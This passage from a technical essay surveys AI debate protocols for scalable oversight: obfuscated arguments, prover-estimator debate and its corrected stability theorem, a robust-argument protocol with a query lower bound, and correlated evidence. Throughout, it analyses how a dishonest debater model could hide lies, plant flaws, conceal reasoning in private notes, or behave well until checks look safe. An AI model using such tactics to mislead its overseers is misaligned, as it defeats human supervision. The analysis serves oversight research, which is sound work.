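Alice can also propose the plan herself, with a justification that the debate then examines step by step. In this form, the theorem covers problems in MA when the checker can also ask for human judgments. Doubly-efficient debate therefore stays within the limit that Barnes and Christiano described. Judging conclusions within that limit takes much less human effort, since people no longer have to read the whole argument. But somebody still has to write out the whole argument, in steps that people could check. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, and when they presented the work in 2024, they listed obfuscated arguments as a problem for future research.

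How much work this takes depends on how much the model's reasoning differs from reasoning that people can follow. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* considers the view that human judgment and AI reasoning are both computations, so one can imitate the other with only a polynomial slowdown. Even if this is right, the slowdown may be too great. If a model takes a million steps and the version people can check needs the square of that number, Alice has to write out a trillion steps. A model may also have learned a quick rule from its training data that people could check only by going through most of the data.

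Debaters can save work by expanding only the disputed part of an argument, but this fails if the opponent can't locate the flaw. Suppose a model solves a problem in 1,000 steps, and each step would take another 1,000 steps to justify to a person. The full argument has a million steps. If Alice writes out her 1,000 steps, Bob disputes one, and she expands only that one, she writes 2,000. But Alice can fill her 1,000 steps with questions that neither debater can answer, such as whether an interval contains a factor of a given number, and answer "no" every time. Bob knows that one answer is wrong but not which, so he has to examine all million steps.

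The same post suggests letting Bob test whether Alice can answer such questions. He multiplies two primes he chose and asks a copy of Alice that hasn't seen the debate whether a certain interval contains a factor of the product. If his number looks like the ones that come up in debates, the copy can't tell that this is a test. Bob knows the factors, so he can expose a false answer. Cryptographers call this kind of secret knowledge a trapdoor.

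But the copy can say that it doesn't know. Counting this against Alice would require showing that Bob's question is about as hard as the ones she claims to have answered. When a commenter raised this, the reply was that nobody knew how to formalise such a condition usefully. Some problems also have no trapdoor. For example, a puzzle may ask for an input that makes a scrambling function produce a certain output. If Bob can choose the output, he can pick an input first and compute the output from it. But if the output has to be zero, he can't create a puzzle with a known solution without solving one himself. In the protocol that Brown-Cohen and Irving proposed in 2025, Bob instead gives probabilities for Alice's claims and doesn't have to locate the flaw.

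## Prover-estimator debate: asking for probabilities instead of the flaw

If neither debater can find the flaw in an argument, a rule that makes Bob identify the flawed step forces him to guess. In *prover-estimator debate*, Alice, the prover, instead breaks her claim into parts, and Bob, the estimator, says how likely each part is to be right. Alice then has to say which of his probabilities is wrong and whether it is too high or too low, which she can't do if she can't find the flaw either.

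The main theorem about this protocol has changed since 2025. The first version incorrectly defined *stability*, the requirement that small errors about the parts of an argument cause only small errors about its conclusion. Chen, Li and Xun found and fixed the mistake, and have since become coauthors of the paper. The corrected theorem appears in the July 2026 version by Brown-Cohen and colleagues.

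### A debate about twelve studies

Suppose a judge must decide whether a teaching method works, and everyone agrees that the answer is "yes" if more than half of twelve studies support it. Eight do, but the judge has time to read only one.

The rewards depend on a number ρ, which says how stable Alice's arguments have to be. If ρ is 4, the debate runs as follows:

1. Alice answers "yes". Bob says that "yes" has a 50 per cent chance of being right. The protocol draws "yes" or "no" at random with these odds, and Alice gets 1/16 of a point if the draw matches her answer.
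2. Alice says whether Bob's 50 per cent is too low, too high or about right. She says it is too low. She then replaces the question with twelve smaller ones, asking of each study whether it supports the method.
3. Bob gives a probability for every combination of answers to the twelve questions. The protocol draws one combination and works out whether it makes the overall answer "yes". On average, Alice gets a quarter of the amount by which Bob's probability of "yes" has risen above 50 per cent. If it has fallen, she loses a quarter of the fall.
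4. Alice picks one study and says whether Bob's probability for it is too low or too high. The judge reads the study. Alice then gains the difference between the verdict and Bob's probability if she had the direction right, and loses it if she had it wrong.

Bob loses whatever Alice gains. In a longer debate, Alice breaks the question she picked into smaller parts, and the second and third steps repeat until the questions are simple enough for the judge. The stakes grow by a factor of ρ from each round to the next. If ρ is 4 and Alice breaks questions down three times, her opening answer is worth up to 1/256 of a point, the next three rounds up to 1/64, 1/16 and 1/4, and the judge's round up to a whole point.

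The protocol also uses a little cross-examination in the last round. A copy of Alice that hasn't seen the debate supplies the piece of the argument that the judge checks, so Alice can't adapt it to what Bob has said.

### Why lying costs Bob

In the example, Bob's 50 per cent is wrong, and an honest Alice has already lost half of her 1/16 because of it. If he now gives the right probabilities for the studies, his probability of "yes" rises to 100 per cent, and she gets 1/8 for having said that 50 was too low, which is more than she lost.

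Bob could instead drop to 0 per cent, in which case Alice loses 1/8. But the answer is "no" only if at least two of the eight supporting studies fail. To make "no" certain, he has to give the studies failure probabilities that add up to at least 2, so he is off by at least a quarter on one or more of them. Alice picks such a study, the judge confirms that it supports the method, and she gets at least 1/4. Her total is then at least 1/32 − 1/8 + 1/4 = 5/32, whereas she would have got only 1/16 if Bob had been honest.

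This works because the argument is stable. A breakdown is *ρ-stable* if an error of at most ε in Bob's probability for each part leads to an error of at most ρε in his probability for the whole. These are *marginal* probabilities, meaning the chance that a part is true whatever happens to the others. For the twelve studies ρ is 4, so if Bob is off by at most 1 percentage point on each study, he is off by at most 4 percentage points on the answer. Li and colleagues also get a ρ of 4 for a majority vote among published papers when two thirds of them support a claim. If a conclusion needs all twelve parts to be true, ρ is 12.

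In a longer debate, Bob can try to spread an error so thinly that no single part looks very wrong. But the largest error can shrink by at most a factor of ρ in each round, while the stakes grow by the same factor, so he gains nothing by putting off being caught. Adding up the rounds shows that his best reply to an honest Alice is to be honest too. She then averages 1/ρ^(d+1) of a point, where d is the number of times she breaks a question down. This is the completeness half of the theorem. If ρ is 4 and d is 3, an honest Alice can guarantee herself an average of at least 1/256 of a point, however much computing power Bob has.

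The guarantee fails if the argument isn't stable enough. Suppose Alice breaks her claim into twelve steps that must all be right, and they are. Bob again starts at 50 per cent, and Alice says this is too low. He then says that exactly one step is wrong, and that it is equally likely to be any of them. His probability for the claim is now 0, so she loses 1/8. Whichever step she picks, his probability is off by only 1/12, so she gets back only 1/12 when the judge confirms the step. She finishes on 1/32 − 1/8 + 1/12, or −1/96, although everything she said was true. Setting ρ to 12 would restore the guarantee but lower it from 1/16 to 1/144.

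### What the correction changed

The 2025 definition limited Bob's errors in *conditional* probabilities, meaning the chance that a part is true given the answers already drawn for earlier parts.

In the example of the twelve studies, if none of Bob's conditional probabilities is off by more than 1 per cent, the failures of different studies are close to independent. Two or more of the eight supporting studies then fail at most about 0.3 per cent of the time. If the limit applies to marginal probabilities instead, Bob can sort the eight studies into four pairs and say that each pair has a 1 per cent chance of failing together. He is still off by only 1 per cent on each study, but by 4 per cent on the answer.

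Bob's conditional probabilities are badly wrong in that second case, because once the first study in a pair has failed, he says the other is certain to fail. But this case arises only 1 per cent of the time. An argument could therefore satisfy the old definition, with errors shrinking on the way up the tree, even though Bob had a way to make them grow. The corrected definition accounts for this. Unlike the old definition, it also lets errors grow by a factor of ρ at each level, but the guaranteed payoff is smaller.

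### Questions Alice can answer herself

The second premise of completeness is that Alice can answer every sub-question she raises. More exactly, a single strategy within her abilities must correctly answer the original question and every question in the tree. Both premises may fail on a small share of questions.

In the comments on Brown-Cohen and Irving's 2025 post, Irving explained why stability isn't enough. Shamir's method, which turns a formula into a polynomial, spreads a single error over almost all of the polynomial's values. Asking about enough of those values would therefore always produce plenty of independent evidence for the right answer, and so a stable argument. But Alice might not be able to compute the values, so she couldn't answer the questions that make up the argument.

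Neither premise has to hold for the other half of the theorem, which deals with a dishonest Alice.

### Why Bob doesn't need to find the flaw

Suppose an argument has five parts, exactly one of which is false. Both debaters know this, but neither knows which part is false. The judge can check any one part.

Bob knows that Alice's claim is false, so he gives it a probability of 0, and she gets nothing for her opening answer. He then says that exactly one of the five parts is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one. This agrees with his opening probability, so she can't gain from any inconsistency. Whichever part she picks, he thinks it is 80 per cent likely to be true. If she says this is too low, she gains 0.2 in four debates out of five and loses 0.8 in the fifth, which averages zero. If she says it is too high, the gains and losses swap, and the average is still zero.

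If there are q parts, Bob gives each one a 1/q chance of being false, and Alice still gains nothing on average. In the debate about whether RSA-2048 is prime, he can divide the chance of finding a factor among her intervals without factoring the number.

He does have to say that exactly one part is false. If he gave each part an independent 80 per cent chance of being true, all five would be true 33 per cent of the time, which contradicts the 0 per cent he started with. Alice could gain from this if she had said that 0 was too low. So the protocol asks for a probability for every combination of answers instead of a separate probability for each part.

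Real arguments are rarely this symmetrical. Alice may know something about where the flaw is likely to be, and Bob then has to take this into account. A weather forecaster who gives a 30 per cent chance of rain every day may be right on average, but someone who has noticed that west winds bring rain can win bets against him. He can prevent this by including the wind in his forecasts. To be safe from a particular opponent, he only needs to account for the patterns that opponent could exploit, and he doesn't have to know which days will be wet.

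The proof makes this precise using *indistinguishability*. Bob's probabilities are indistinguishable from the truth if every test Alice could run on a set of answers gives nearly the same average result on the true answers as on answers drawn from his probabilities. The averages are over all the training questions.

To construct such a Bob, the proof starts by making every combination of answers equally likely. If Alice has a test that can tell his answers from the true ones, the proof adjusts his probabilities slightly to make that test less effective, then looks for another test. This method is called online gradient descent, and a standard result limits how many corrections it can take. With five parts, and a test's results on Bob's answers and the true ones allowed to differ by up to 1 per cent, the limit is about three million. The finished Bob only has to repeat the list of corrections,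 which he can do without knowing the truth.

Nobody could build Bob this way, because each correction requires comparing his answers with the true ones, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that getting those would take exponential computing power. Their proof shows that a good enough Bob exists and isn't too large, but training still has to find him.

With this Bob, Alice's average payoff is at most

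(share of questions she answers correctly) × 1/ρ^(d+1) + η,

where η is a margin that Bob can reduce by computing more. If ρ is 4 and d is 3, an Alice who gives the right answer half the time can average at most 1/512 plus the margin, while an honest Alice with stable arguments can get 1/256.

### How much more Bob has to compute

The claim that Bob needs computation comparable to Alice's is true only in a theorist's sense. The size of the circuit that computes his probabilities grows in proportion to

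q × 2^(3q) × n × d² / η²,

and he may call on Alice's own strategy at every gate. Here n is the length of the question. The factor 2^(3q) comes from working with every combination of answers, and it is 32,768 if Alice breaks each question into five parts. With twelve parts it is about 69 billion. The theorem therefore treats q as a fixed number that doesn't grow with the question.

The margin η also adds a lot of work. Alice's reward for being right is only 1/256 in the example, so η has to be much smaller than that. If η is a hundredth of 1/256, the formula gives about 10¹⁵ × n, not including an unspecified constant in the theorem. A tree with three levels and five parts per question has 125 leaves, so examining them all would take far less work.

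Larger trees don't necessarily help. Since η has to shrink along with Alice's reward, each extra level multiplies the bound on Bob's work by about ρ², or 16, and the number of leaves by q. The bound grows more slowly than the tree only if q is greater than ρ². With 24 studies, 16 of them supportive, ρ is still 4 and the condition holds. But 2^(3q) is then about 5 × 10²¹, and the tree needs well over a hundred levels before the bound on Bob's work falls below the work a full search takes.

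This is only an upper limit on what Bob needs, and a trained model may find good probabilities with much less work. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open how much lower the limit could be. The theorem shows that the number of steps Bob needs doesn't grow as fast as it would if he had to factor large numbers, but it doesn't show that the protocol is practical to run.

The protocol does improve on random guessing in another way. If Bob picked parts at random in an ordinary recursive debate with q parts at each of d levels, he would reach a single flaw in one debate out of q^d. With twelve parts and three levels, that is one in 1,728. Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that training with their protocol needs a number of debates proportional to ρ^d before it gets a useful signal. With ρ = 4 and three levels, ρ^d is 64.

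### A Bob for each Alice, and a guarantee on average

The construction builds Bob's strategy from corrections for Alice's particular tests, so it works only after her strategy is fixed. The theorem therefore describes a Stackelberg equilibrium with Alice as the leader.

The proof shows that if neither debater could improve their payoff by as much as ε/ρ^(d+1), Alice is wrong on less than a fraction 5ε of the questions. To keep her error rate below 5 per cent when ρ is 4 and d is 3, training has to bring each debater's payoff to within about 1/25,600 of a point of the best they could get. The two premises about Alice's arguments must also fail only very rarely, because she earns about 1/256 of a point on an ordinary question but can lose many times that on one where her argument is unstable or she can't answer her own sub-questions.

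To get close to such an equilibrium, Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend updating Bob several times for every update to Alice, so that she always learns against a Bob who has adapted to her. This is reasonable, but it doesn't guarantee that Bob will find the best reply.

The theorem's claims about a dishonest Alice hold only on average over the questions. If she is wrong about one unusual kind of question that makes up a thousandth of the training set, her average payoff falls by about a thousandth, and the 5 per cent limit does not rule this out. This could be serious if the unusual questions are the dangerous ones, or if they become more common once people start using the system.

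The result of a single debate is also weak evidence of whether Alice was honest. In the argument with five parts, she lied and still gained 0.2 in four debates out of five, which is more than three times the 1/16 that honesty guarantees in a debate of that length when ρ is 4. Lying is unprofitable on average because of the occasional large loss. Training can rely on that average because it covers many debates, but someone who needs the answer to one important question can't.

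In July 2026, Brown-Cohen and colleagues thought that an analysis based on averages was necessary. Three months later, Li and colleagues published a protocol for the same class of problems whose guarantee holds for every individual question.

### Debaters who know the same things

Suppose Alice planted the flaw in the third part of her argument, and Bob gives every part an 80 per cent chance of being true. She picks the third part, says that 80 per cent is too high, and gains 0.8 when the judge finds the flaw. She therefore gets a large reward for exposing the flaw in her own dishonest answer.

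In a comment on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, Gurkenglas asked what happens in this case, when Alice knows where the flaw is and Bob doesn't. Irving replied that the two debaters have access to the same heuristics, as they would if they were copies of one model. Gurkenglas expected there were good reasons to assume that Alice can't hide a flaw from Bob, but couldn't find the assumption stated anywhere. Irving agreed that they hadn't stated it explicitly, because they had taken similar debaters for granted for years.

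Formally, the assumption is that Bob can run Alice's strategy at any gate. He can find out what she would say about each part, or which part she would pick, and use the answers to set his probabilities. If Alice always picked the third part and said its probability was too high, Bob could predict that and adjust the probability beforehand.

This condition is hard to meet for trained models. Alice could multiply two large primes in her private notes and then build a sub-question around the product. A copy of her that hasn't seen the notes couldn't factor the number, so Bob would learn nothing by asking it. Irving answered that Bob should be able to see either Alice's thoughts or her context, and that Alice and Bob should be similar models. He accepted that if Alice is much stronger than Bob or very different from him, she may be able to make arguments he can't defend against.

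Self-play between copies satisfies part of this condition, but giving Bob access to Alice's notes is a separate design choice. Training also has to make the debaters somewhat different, since one learns to build arguments and the other to estimate probabilities. It is unclear how similar they have to remain.

### What remains of the original problem

When the paper came out, Barnes, who had described obfuscated arguments in 2020, was impressed by the technical work. But she didn't think it should change anyone's mind much about whether these arguments are a problem for debate and similar methods. She also thought the title was a bit misleading because it claimed to avoid obfuscation. Irving agreed with her comment. The July 2026 version has the same title, although its abstract claims only to "mitigate" the problem.

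Jacob Pfau, a co-author of the 2025 safety case sketch, asked Barnes why she didn't think it mattered more. He suggested that she might already have known that obfuscation threatens only completeness, or that she might think proving a small Bob exists is too weak to be useful in practice. Barnes replied that it was mainly because the protocol doesn't solve the examples in the original post. She had always understood the task as telling a certain class of honest arguments apart from obfuscated ones.

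The argument with twelve necessary steps illustrates her point. Bob can give the same probabilities whether every step is right or one is wrong and nobody can find it, and Alice can gain very little from the difference. The trees from the physics debates, which often required the judge to be almost certain of a single claim, seem open to the same tactic.

Barnes hoped for a protocol that could recognise arguments, such as the proof of a primality test, that the debaters understand well enough to notice any flaw. Prover-estimator debate doesn't check whether they would notice one. It favours Alice if her argument is stable, but otherwise doesn't guarantee that an honest argument will win.

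Brown-Cohen and Irving answered that stability is required "for usefulness, but not for safety". If Alice has only unstable arguments for a correct answer, the protocol may reject that answer, but it still won't reward her for lying. Brown-Cohen and colleagues add that the protocol has to reject unstable arguments because it can't distinguish true ones from false ones. Alice needs only one stable argument, and training should teach her to use it if she can find it.

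This is a fair description of the theorem, but "safety" here means only that Alice can't get a high reward by lying. If she can't get one by being honest either, she has no reason to prefer the right answer, and training may leave her with wrong answers. Developers could in principle notice this from her low reward and decide not to trust her, but they would still need another way to supervise her on those questions.

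## How robust an argument must be, and a limit on every protocol

In prover-estimator debate, Bob's best strategy depends on Alice's, and the guarantee against lies holds only on average over many questions. In October 2026, Li and colleagues published a protocol that handles the same class of problems without either limitation. It is also simpler, because Bob doesn't estimate probabilities. He either shows that a few errors could overturn Alice's argument, in which case she loses, or picks one part of it at random to examine.

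### A debate about 99 papers

Suppose everyone agrees that a claim is true if most of the 99 published papers on the subject are sound and support it. The debate runs as follows:

1. Alice answers "yes". She breaks the question into 99 smaller ones, one for each paper, and answers all of them. If her answers don't add up to a "yes", she loses immediately.
2. Bob works out how sensitive the conclusion is to errors in her answers. If the sensitivity is above a limit ρ, which the rules fix in advance, she loses.
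3. Otherwise, Bob picks one paper at random, and Alice has to defend her answer about it by breaking that question down in the same way.
4. After d rounds, the judge answers the last question Bob picked. Alice wins if the judge agrees with her.

Suppose Alice says that 66 papers support the claim. A majority is 50, so if the claim is false, she must be wrong about at least 17 of the 66. Even if Bob doesn't know which papers are flawed, he can pick one of the 66 at random and have at least a 17 in 66 chance, or slightly more than 1 in 4, of picking one she is wrong about.

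If Alice says that only 50 papers support the claim, she may be wrong about just one of them. Bob's chance of picking it is then 1 in 50.

### How Bob decides where to look

Most arguments combine their parts in more complicated ways than a vote. Li and colleagues handle these with a quantity called *fractional block sensitivity*. A *sensitive block* is a set of parts that would change the conclusion if Alice were wrong about all of them and right about everything else. In the example with 66 supporting papers, any 17 of them form a sensitive block.

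Give each sensitive block B a weight w(B) of at least 0. The fractional block sensitivity is the answer to this problem:

maximise the sum of all w(B), such that for every part i, the weights of the blocks that contain i add up to at most 1.

This is a *linear program*, meaning that both the quantity to maximise and the limits are weighted sums. If the maximum is ρ, Alice can hide her lies by picking block B with probability w(B)/ρ, where w(B) is the block's weight in the solution, and lying about exactly the parts in it. Each part is then false with probability at most 1/ρ, so Bob's chance of finding a lie is at most 1/ρ whichever part he checks.

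Every linear program has a *dual*, a second program with the same optimum. Here the dual gives each part i a weight t(i) of at least 0:

minimise the sum of all t(i), such that in every sensitive block, the weights of the parts add up to at least 1.

Bob uses this solution to search, picking part i with probability t(i)/ρ. If Alice's conclusion is wrong, the parts she is wrong about form a sensitive block, so their weights add up to at least 1. Bob therefore picks one of them with probability at least 1/ρ. Since the two programs have the same optimum, neither side can do better.

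For a vote, Bob gives every supporting paper the same weight, but some arguments need unequal weights. Suppose a drug is effective if its trial records are genuine and most of twelve studies support it. Alice says that the records are genuine and that eight studies support the drug. Her argument would fail if she lied about the records alone or about two of the eight studies. Bob gives the records a weight of 1 and each of the eight studies a weight of ½, so ρ is 5. He checks the records one time in five and each study one time in ten, so he has a 1 in 5 chance of catching either lie. If he checked all nine parts equally often, he would catch a lie about the records only one time in nine.

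Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that fractional block sensitivity, taken at the correct answers, equals the stability number ρ in prover-estimator debate. The two are equal because the dishonest debater solves the same linear program in both settings. In prover-estimator debate, a dishonest Bob tries to overturn a true conclusion while being only slightly wrong about each part. In the setting of fractional block sensitivity, a dishonest Alice tries to support a false conclusion while keeping each part unlikely to be false.

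The robust computations that Chen and colleagues studied are a special case. If a conclusion survives errors in up to 1 per cent of its parts, ρ is at most 100. Chen and colleagues' protocol needs a description of the whole computation at the start, whereas Li and colleagues let Alice build the tree as the debate goes on.

Bob's calculation is easy for a vote. But a rule with q parts has up to 2^q sets of parts that could be sensitive blocks, so a complicated rule with many parts might be hard for him to analyse.

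### What robustness saves

If Alice breaks every question into 99 parts and the debate lasts three rounds, the full tree has 99³, or 970,299, leaves. In each round, Bob has at least a 1/ρ chance of moving from one wrong answer to another, so a single run of the debate exposes a lie with probability at least 1/ρ³. The table shows the results if all of Alice's breakdowns are of the same kind.

| Each conclusion depends on | ρ | Chance of catching a lie per run | Runs for a 95 per cent chance |
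|---|---|---|---|
| A majority, with two thirds in favour | 4 | 1 in 64 | about 190 |
| A majority, with 50 of 99 in favour | 50 | 1 in 125,000 | about 374,000 |
| All 99 steps of a proof | 99 | 1 in 970,299 | about 2.9 million |

The judge answers one question per run, so in the first case about 190 answers replace 970,299. Sampling doesn't help with the proof, because reading every leaf once would take less effort.

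A small ρ helps only if it is smaller than the number of parts. Suppose Alice splits a computation of a million steps in half, then splits one of the halves, and so on for 20 rounds. Both halves have to be right, so ρ is only 2. But 2²⁰ is about a million, so Bob's chance of reaching a single wrong step is no better than if he picked a step at random.

### What the new protocol improves

Honesty is now a dominant strategy for both debaters. If Alice has a tree that stays within the limit and can answer every question in it, she wins every run whatever Bob does. In the example, she must answer only 99 questions in each of three rounds, or 297 per run. Bob can use the same strategy against every dishonest Alice. She gains nothing by planting a flaw where she expects him to overlook it, because his choice depends on the structure of her argument and not on guesses about her. He therefore doesn't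 need access to her notes or her strategy, whereas in prover-estimator debate he does.

The guarantee also holds for each individual question. If Alice lies only about one rare kind of question, Bob is as likely to catch her there as anywhere else.

A single run is still weak evidence, because a liar with a 1 in 64 chance of exposure wins 63 times out of 64. Repeating the debate solves this if the judge is perfectly reliable, because an honest Alice then never loses and one loss proves that she lied. But if the judge makes a random mistake on one question in 100, an honest Alice loses about twice in 190 runs on average, and a dishonest one about five times. A single loss then proves nothing, so developers would have to measure how often she loses, which takes many more runs.

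The new protocol also doesn't distinguish an obfuscated argument from a long correct proof. Alice's claim that none of a million intervals contains a factor of RSA-2048 has a ρ of a million, so Bob can reject it without factoring anything. But he would also reject a correct proof with a million necessary steps, so Barnes's original problem remains.

### Why no protocol can do much better

Li and colleagues also prove a limit on every protocol that can learn about human judgment only by asking questions. They treat Bob and the judge as a single checker who sees Alice's whole tree at once, can talk to her freely, and can choose each question based on earlier answers. This makes the task easier than it is in a real debate, so any limit on the checker also applies to real protocols.

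Suppose two thirds of the parts support the conclusion at every level of a three-level tree. In a second world, people would give different answers at some of the leaves. These leaves are chosen by picking 17 of the 66 supporting parts at random at the top level, then 17 of the 66 under each chosen part at each of the next two levels. Changing the answers at all 4,913 of these leaves changes the conclusion, but any particular leaf has at most about a 1 in 59 chance of being among them. A checker who asks ten questions therefore has at most a 17 per cent chance of asking about a changed leaf. If the checker misses them all, the two worlds look the same, even though their correct conclusions are opposite.

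In general, if every breakdown in a tree of depth d has a sensitivity of at least ρ, a checker who asks m questions can behave differently in the two worlds with probability at most m/ρ^d. To be right with probability at least 1 − ε in both worlds, the checker needs at least

m = (1 − 2ε) × ρ^d

questions. If ρ is 4, d is 3 and ε is 5 per cent, this is 58, while the protocol needs about 190. The bound applies to each particular tree and not just to the hardest ones, which is why Li and colleagues call their protocol *instance-optimal*. They mean that no protocol can improve on how its cost grows, although one might still save a constant factor.

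The bound counts Bob's questions as well as the judge's, including Bob's predictions of how a person would judge something. Doubly-efficient debate needs only one answer from the judge, but the debaters have to work through all 970,299 leaves. So the theorem shows that Bob and the judge together need at least ρ^d questions, but not that people must answer that many themselves. It also assumes that every leaf is a different question, whereas if 99 steps depend on the same fact, one answer settles them all.

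The most important assumption is that human judgment is a *black box*, so a person's answer to one question implies nothing about their answer to another. This is a conservative assumption, but people don't behave this way. Someone who accepts that a word means "harvest" in one sentence will probably accept the same translation in the next. A protocol that could rely on such patterns might need far fewer than ρ^d questions.

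Nobody knows which patterns would be reliable enough. Chen and colleagues see their result about low-degree polynomials as a first step towards handling judgments that a simple machine-learning model could learn. But a model can predict most human judgments and still be wrong about the few that a dishonest debater steers towards. Li and colleagues think it implausible that the classical methods for opening the black box will work for people, because that would essentially require reading the code that implements human judgment. They hope that a weaker assumption might be enough. They also suggest that Bob might be able to exploit the limits on Alice's computing power, but they have no method for this.

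### Science, law and mathematics

Whether ρ^d is small enough to be useful depends on what real arguments look like. Brown-Cohen and colleagues expect ρ to be a small constant when people combine many pieces of uncertain evidence, as in empirical science and legal arguments. They suggest a similar approach to software. Alice supplies enough tests to make it likely that the code works, even if no single test proves much, rather than asking the judge to accept that every line is right.

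Mathematical proofs are the opposite case, because one wrong step invalidates the proof. This may not matter much for formal proofs, since a program such as Lean can check every step without a debate. It matters more for long chains of reasoning in ordinary language, where a human has to judge every step.

Law includes both kinds of argument. Chen and colleagues' example of a contract in which every passage must be correct is as fragile as a proof. A trial can be somewhere in between. Suppose a theft conviction requires that the defendant took something, that it belonged to someone else, that the owner didn't consent, and that the defendant meant to keep it. All four must be true, so ρ is 4 at this level. If a majority of twelve pieces of evidence decides each one, and eight of the twelve point the same way, ρ is also 4 at the next level. A run then catches a lie with probability at least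 1 in 16, although there are 48 pieces of evidence. An argument can therefore include a few fragile steps as long as most of its width comes from overlapping evidence.

### Buying stability with votes

Brown-Cohen and Irving proposed a general way to make arguments stable, in which Alice replaces each human judgment with a majority vote over many independent pieces of evidence. The idea goes back to John von Neumann's work on correcting errors. They reported a proof that this works whenever there is enough independent evidence. But the proof used the 2025 definition of stability, and under the corrected definition, voting can't turn a long, fragile proof into one that needs few resources.

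Suppose a proof has 99 necessary steps, and Alice finds 101 pieces of evidence for each, all favourable. A majority vote of the evidence decides each step, so 51 pieces must be wrong to make one step false, and ρ for that step is 101/51, or about 2. The proof still needs all 99 steps, so Bob's chance of catching a lie is about 1 in 196, down from 1 in 99 without the votes. Sampling saves a lot of work compared with reading all 9,999 leaves of the tree, but most of those leaves exist only because of the votes.

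Voting does help with people's occasional random mistakes about the evidence, as long as those mistakes are independent.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues add an exception to the claim that stability matters only for usefulness. If Alice gets stability by voting, safety requires the evidence to be independent. The protocol doesn't check this, and no number of questions to the judge about individual pieces of evidence can establish it.

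### When the evidence shares a mistake

Suppose the 66 papers that support a claim all rely on the same faulty dataset. If the judge can see the fault, the debate works very well, because Alice is wrong about all 66 papers and Bob will find an error in whichever one he picks. If the judge can't see it, every paper passes inspection and Alice wins every run, even though the claim is false. The mistake is in the rule everyone accepted at the start, that a majority of these papers settles the question. Li and colleagues require that people can easily verify such a rule, but people could verify this one only if they knew where the papers got their data.

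Even a slight correlation can do a lot of damage. *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate’s stability construction*, a post that no specialist had checked when it appeared, applies two standard results from statistics. If the errors of any two votes have a correlation of r, then n votes reduce random variation only as much as

n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

independent votes would. With r = 0.01, 10,000 votes are worth about 99, and no number of votes is worth more than 100.

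For a majority vote, the loss can be much greater than this suggests. If each of 100 independent votes is wrong 10 per cent of the time, the majority is wrong less than once in a billion billion cases. If the error rate stays the same but the errors have a correlation of 0.01, the majority could be wrong in as many as about one in 180 cases, even with unlimited votes, by Cantelli's inequality, the second result in the post. In the worst case, a shared blind spot occasionally makes just over half of the votes wrong at once.

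Checking each piece of evidence separately won't reveal the correlation, because each is wrong exactly as often as before. The post suggests estimating the correlation from past debates with the same debater, and distrusting a vote when the worst case is too bad. This requires past debates whose right answers were eventually found, and a dishonest debater could behave well until the estimate looked safe. The debaters could also argue about whether the evidence is independent, but that argument needs its own evidence, which may share a flaw too.

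The software tests have the same weakness. If one model writes both the program and a thousand tests for it, all the tests may omit an input that the program also fails to handle.

### How common robust arguments are

Li and colleagues consider the limit on sensitivity very natural for questions that depend on imprecise human judgment. People should distrust an argument that needs dozens of such judgments and fails if any one of them is wrong. Chen and colleagues similarly argue that a conclusion doesn't mean very much if it changes whenever a few error-prone human answers change. On this view, a protocol that rejects fragile arguments loses little, because people shouldn't have believed those arguments anyway.

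This is persuasive when each judgment is unreliable. If a person judges each step correctly 99 per cent of the time, independently, they have only a 37 per cent chance of judging all the steps in a 99-step chain correctly. But it doesn't apply when people can judge each step almost perfectly, as they can in a careful proof. Such an argument is fragile in the mathematical sense but still gives good reason to believe the conclusion.

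Barnes was more doubtful in her 2025 comments on prover-estimator debate. She said it seemed pretty easy to find things a model knows but can't support with an argument that is both stable and short enough. Her example, which she credited to Christiano, was translating a language that survives only in untranslated texts. However many sentences seem to support a translation, they all depend on the same dictionary. Barnes allowed that such cases might be relatively rare. She also pointed out that stability and length trade off against each other, so what matters is how quickly the judge gains evidence about who is lying while exploring the tree.

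Pfau was unsure what independent evidence would look like for some questions. He imagined asking whether a textbook uses one theorem to prove another, when the debaters can see the proof but the judge can't. A dishonest debater could present a different proof that is also correct, and the honest debater would have to argue about which proof is more natural. Pfau wanted to turn such questions into a dataset to measure how often stable arguments exist. Brown-Cohen and Irving left open whether most questions have stable arguments.

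How robust an argument Alice can make may depend on which side of the question is true. Suppose a contract has 500 clauses and is acceptable only if none of them is ruinous. If one clause is ruinous, Alice can point to it, and ρ is 1 because her conclusion depends on that clause alone. If all the clauses are fine, her argument needs 500 correct judgments, so ρ is 500. If the limit on ρ is 4, she then loses whether she truthfully says that the contract is acceptable or falsely says that it isn't. She is in the same position when a program has no hidden backdoor, unless she can find an argument that doesn't depend on checking every part.

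## Telling failures in principle from failures in practice

An honest Alice who defends a contract of 500 harmless clauses will lose under the new protocol no matter how long she trains, but a Bob who misses an obvious lie because his training stopped too early may only need more training. To tell such cases apart, we can list the ideal conditions and ask whether the failure would remain if they all held. If so, it is a failure in principle; otherwise, it is a failure in practice.

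For most of the theorems so far, the list looks something like this:

- Both debaters play as well as their stated limits allow.
- They want only to win.
- Whatever one debater gains, the other loses.
- Every statement has one fixed meaning.
- The judge decides every leaf correctly, whatever the debaters say.

Whether a failure counts as one in principle depends on what is assumed about the debaters. The problem of obfuscated arguments disappears if they have unlimited computing power but remains if both have the same limited power, so calling obfuscation a failure in principle means little without specifying how much computing power the debaters have.

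This also makes it easy to cheat, because we could classify any failure as practical by adding "this never happens" to the list of conditions. We should at least be able to state each condition without mentioning the failure. The classification is also more useful if real systems can come close to meeting the conditions.

### What training produces

No real system will play perfectly, so it matters how nearly perfect debaters behave. Irving and colleagues distinguished the question of whether such debaters are honest from the question of whether practical training can produce them. They hoped that debaters near the optimum would sometimes miss arguments but not deliberately mislead the judge, and admitted that this hope was "far from a solid argument". A game that rewards lying as soon as play is slightly imperfect has faulty rules, and it fails in principle for any system we could build.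 The failure is practical if nearly perfect play is honest but training doesn't reach it. For example, debaters may forget how to catch lies during training, which developers can sometimes prevent by also training them against earlier versions of their opponents.

Good play is hard to find partly because a debater has so many possible moves. A debater who can write 1,000 bits of text has N = 2¹⁰⁰⁰ options, far too many for the usual learning methods, which have to consider each one. In *Playing Large Games with Oracles and AI Debate*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2023) looked for methods that avoid this. They measured *regret*, which here means how much more a player would have won by always playing the single option that turned out best. In a zero-sum game, if both players' average regret shrinks towards zero, their average play approaches a Nash equilibrium.

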